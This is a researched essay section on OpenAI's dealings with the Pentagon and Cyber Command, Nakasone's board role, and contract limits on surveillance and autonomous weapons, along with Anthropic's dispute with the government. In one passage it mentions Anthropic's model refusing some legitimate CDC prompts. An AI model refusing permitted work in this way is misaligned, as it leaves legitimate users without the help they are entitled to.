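### Nakasone and Cyber Command

Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, objected to Nakasone's appointment the day after OpenAI announced it. On X he called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" and told people never to trust OpenAI or its products (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*). He wrote that there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board, but did not say what it was.

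People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell anyone else. The worry was presumably that a former head of the NSA, which collects communications, might see those conversations as a source of intelligence or make it easier for his old colleagues to ask for them. Snowden offered no evidence that either had happened. He already distrusted OpenAI and had earlier criticized it for keeping its training data and model weights from the public.

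Nakasone's record fits Snowden's suspicion and OpenAI's stated reason, that it needed his help with cybersecurity, equally well. Someone who has run an agency that breaks into networks also knows how to defend them. His place on the Safety and Security Committee made the appointment more sensitive. The committee had replaced a safety team that OpenAI disbanded after several of its leaders quit, according to Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024).

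A contract that came to light in 2026 raised a different question about Nakasone's role. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Jack Poulson reported that OpenAI had a $3.5 million agreement to provide "AI platform training" to the command, which Nakasone used to lead. Poulson described it as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, about 75 percent more than the Pentagon had committed under the better-known contract with a $200 million ceiling.

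HigherGov's copy of the award record, *HB00012690001* (2025), confirms the main facts. In October 2025, Cyber Command awarded OpenAI Public Sector a one-year agreement starting on the 16th and committed the full amount at once. Like the larger contract, it is an other transaction agreement. The record lists it as competed but does not give the number of bidders. Poulson blamed the lack of attention partly on disclosure rules, since USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site, does not have to include such agreements. The government had also begun to require a login for the database that does include them.

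Poulson noted that the contract was active on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that OpenAI's services would not be used by "intelligence agencies like the NSA". The contract was consistent with the announcement, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But Nakasone had run Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time, and a reader of the announcement could easily have assumed that OpenAI did no business with either.

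The timing does not show that Nakasone influenced the award. He had left Cyber Command 20 months before the contract began and had been on OpenAI's board for 16 months, while the company sought many kinds of government customers. The contract was for training, so it does not support Snowden's charge, which was about access to private data. The contract does create an apparent conflict of interest, which OpenAI could have addressed by saying whether Nakasone had stayed out of the matter. Poulson asked what steps the company had taken to deal with any real or perceived conflict, and it did not respond.

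## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

OpenAI and its critics disagree in large part over predictions that nobody could check in 2024. OpenAI expected its rules and safeguards to keep military use within bounds, while critics expected the work to drift toward combat. Each side also had to guess what the Pentagon would do if OpenAI refused to work with it. Contracts, court records and product launches from 2026 now allow a partial check of these predictions.

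### Do a company's written limits hold?

OpenAI's ban on military use seems not to have stopped the Pentagon from trying its models through Microsoft while the ban was still in force. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarized a WIRED report in which unnamed sources said the Pentagon experimented with the models in 2023. Microsoft sold access to them through its cloud service, Azure OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year under Microsoft's terms, but did not say when the Pentagon got it.

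OpenAI's usage policies applied to its own customers. A Pentagon office that got the same model from Microsoft had agreed to Microsoft's rules, so it could use the model for military work without breaking any promise to OpenAI. To prevent this, OpenAI would have needed to write its ban on military use into its agreement with Microsoft. WIRED's sources described experiments, not large-scale use, but if they were right, deleting the ban in January 2024 removed less protection than critics assumed.

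By 2026 the Pentagon wanted suppliers to give up such limits altogether. In a 9 January memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a provision lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own rules forbid it.

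OpenAI accepted the term a month later, when it agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its roughly three million staff. Albergotti reported that the company had spent months deliberating over whether its employees would tolerate the deal. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's standard safeguards, so the model could still refuse a request that the contract allowed. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), the company's announcement, described those safeguards as "supporting all lawful uses" but did not explain what would happen if one of them blocked a lawful task. The remaining limit was therefore in the software, which OpenAI can adjust without changing any public rule.

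On 27 February OpenAI went further and agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its account of the deal, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, set out three "red lines" that barred using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

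The contract language that OpenAI published is narrower. It allows the model to be used for "all lawful purposes" and bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. On surveillance, the original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, pointed out that agencies can legally buy Americans' data from brokers. He told Nolan (*OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026) that letting AI analyze enough of it could amount to mass surveillance.

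OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement on 2 March. The new text prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, expressly including surveillance that uses bought personal data, which addresses most of Jain's example. It does less to address a problem raised by Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt. Intelligence agencies collecting communications abroad under Executive Order 12333 also pick up some Americans' messages, and a ban on "deliberate" monitoring doesn't clearly cover what an agency does with messages it collected by accident. The Pentagon also gave an assurance that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services, but this assurance does not appear in the contract language that OpenAI published.

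Jain also worried that the government could change the policies on which the contract relies. OpenAI replied that the agreement refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". However, the published extract gives a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The clause on human control mentions law, regulation and policy with no date. An unpublished part of the contract may tie it to the current versions, but outsiders can't verify OpenAI's claim.

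OpenAI puts more weight on the technical design. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that it controls, including classifiers (programs that detect prohibited uses). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are to stay involved. The company will not install models on "edge devices", such as a drone's onboard computer, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed there. This restriction is an obstacle for a weapon that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio. But a model in a data center could still choose targets for someone else's weapon, and only the contract and the classifiers could prevent that use.

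This is still more than Anthropic had. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restrictions on military use were purely contractual, because the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used its models. OpenAI's February amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, but the government blacked out all of it. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

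Some of OpenAI's staff were unconvinced, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned over the agreement. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation than they got, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She objected mainly to the process and said she still respected Altman. Altman himself had called the deal "definitely rushed", and the company had to amend it within three days, which supports her complaint. OpenAI replied that its red lines were "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", which is a simpler promise than the one in the contract.

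It is harder to establish whether the limits have held in practice. OpenAI says its design lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines, but it has not published the results of any check. A supplier may know little about how the military uses its tools. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Intercept reported that he did not know.

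### Can office and defensive work stay apart from combat?

In 2025 OpenAI described its Pentagon contract mainly in terms of health care, purchasing data and cyber defense. The Intercept obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages on four companies' contracts, and they show a broader purpose. The companies were to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications ranging from logistics to intelligence and warfighting.

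The Intercept dates all four contracts to July 2025, but the Pentagon announced OpenAI's on 16 June and the other three in July. The Intercept has been suing OpenAI since 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT without permission. The lawsuit may be a reason to discount its commentary, but it doesn't change the contract language the outlet quotes.

Each contract provides for the Pentagon and the company to exchange information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions and threats, partly to inform how they develop and release their technology. In return, the companies would comment on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models performed and forecast the risks of future ones. Engineers and policy experts would join officials in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through simulated scenarios. The Pentagon hoped this would help refine the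 models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

This arrangement makes it difficult to separate office work from the military's other uses of a model. If a company improves a model using briefings on military operations, the model may also get better at whatever else the military uses it for. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, went further and said the engineers were helping to build systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The published passages don't establish that, since they don't describe any targeting product. The descriptions of work that the government later added to the contracts might show whether she is right, but the government has redacted them.

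Under the amendment of 27 February 2026, OpenAI's engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. The amendment does not show that any have been sent, but this permission goes well beyond the administrative help that OpenAI advertised in 2025.

The papers also started a dispute over how rarely the Pentagon wanted its models to refuse requests. A version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003 includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and nothing it received was marked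 as a draft.

Before publishing, The Intercept asked the government whether this was the real contract. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Pentagon official Trevor Tiedeman then suggested the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, but he stopped answering questions. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without saying when.

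OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to such language, and that the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI objected. The Pentagon's spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. Unlike Evans's statement, Bliss's would be true even if an earlier version had contained the phrase and a later one had replaced it. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

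By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause. The signed paper and the lawyer's first answer suggest that it did, but both parties now deny it. Only the executed version of P00003 could settle the question.

It is also unclear what "minimal" would have meant. Heidy Khlaaf read it as "little or no safeguards". A less alarming reading is possible, because safeguards for the public sometimes hinder legitimate government work. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the company had to resolve the problem with the agency, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. But the consumer version of ChatGPT also refuses to rank targets for a drone strike, and a military customer might want that refusal removed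 too. The contract papers do not specify which kind of request the Pentagon had in mind.

So far the separation has held best on GenAI.mil. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. OpenAI gave the practical reason that ChatGPT needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. One OpenAI official suggested using it to draft transport requests and reconcile supply records instead. However, the Pentagon is testing other tools for combat, and the "all lawful uses" term would permit it to use ChatGPT for combat later.

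OpenAI's part in a drone project shows how hard the line can be to draw. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* reported that OpenAI had partnered with two companies competing to develop voice-controlled drone swarms for the Pentagon. Two people familiar with the work said OpenAI's technology would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not fly the drones, handle weapons or select targets. That job is modest, similar to dictation, but it is also a link in the chain of command, which Lucy Suchman counts as part of the weapon. The article mentions no restriction limiting the swarm to defense.

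Little is known about how well any of this has worked. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have published an evaluation of the 2025 prototypes. By March 2026, the government had committed only about one percent of the funding ceiling for them. The Intercept reported that the prototypes became the basis for tools now running on classified networks, which would mean they were good enough to continue with.

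ChatGPT did not reach GenAI.mil until 31 August 2026, nearly seven months after OpenAI announced it. The platform then had 1.7 million users, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May, the Pentagon had claimed that GenAI.mil cut many tasks "from months to days" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Those figures are not evidence about OpenAI's models, because troops were using Google's Gemini at the time.

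Even less is public about the Anduril partnership. Military Times noted when the partnership began that Anduril was already supplying hardware and software for the Pentagon's Replicator program. Since then, neither company appears to have published test results or announced a working counter-drone system that uses OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether the system has saved soldiers or ever left the laboratory. The employees who asked in 2024 what would stop Anduril from using the system against crewed aircraft still have no public answer.

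### Would abstaining have changed anything?

Refusing the 2025 contract would not have let OpenAI keep advanced AI out of the Pentagon. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. Google, xAI and Anthropic each took a contract with the same $200 million ceiling within a month of OpenAI's. This supports the defenders' claim that the military would have turned to other suppliers, but it weakens any suggestion that the Pentagon urgently needed OpenAI.

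Anthropic's later refusal is the closest thing to a test. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data.

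On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns, and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI announced its classified-network agreement within hours.

Hegseth was right about the other vendors. On 1 May the Pentagon signed classified-network agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use". Anthropic's refusal kept it out of these agreements and did not persuade the Pentagon to adopt Anthropic's terms for everyone. OpenAI had asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms and to settle with Anthropic, partly to calm the dispute. It also told officials that they should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the Pentagon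 did so anyway.

Still, the vendors were not interchangeable. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic was the only AI company cleared to operate in the military's classified systems when the talks collapsed. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires. His department kept negotiating with Anthropic even after punishing it. US Central Command reportedly used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite the ban. Preparing ChatGPT just for unclassified work took from February to the end of August.

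A refusal can therefore delay the Pentagon and deny it a model it prefers, at least for some months. Several companies refusing together would have had much more bargaining power than Anthropic had alone. But Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" before OpenAI did, so OpenAI would have had to persuade them to join a refusal. The safeguards OpenAI kept on GenAI.mil somewhat support the argument that a careful supplier does more good by working with the Pentagon than by refusing, but nobody has published evidence that those safeguards ever stopped a harmful request.

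Refusing also cost Anthropic business. In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, the first time it had applied the label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon canceled Anthropic's contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

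The Pentagon's supporters think this was a reasonable response to a supplier that wanted too much power. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His argument justifies choosing another supplier but not, by itself, telling every defense contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic, as Hegseth did.

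The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. On 27 August, the federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

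On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, and a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks losing its business with other defense contractors as well as its Pentagon contract.
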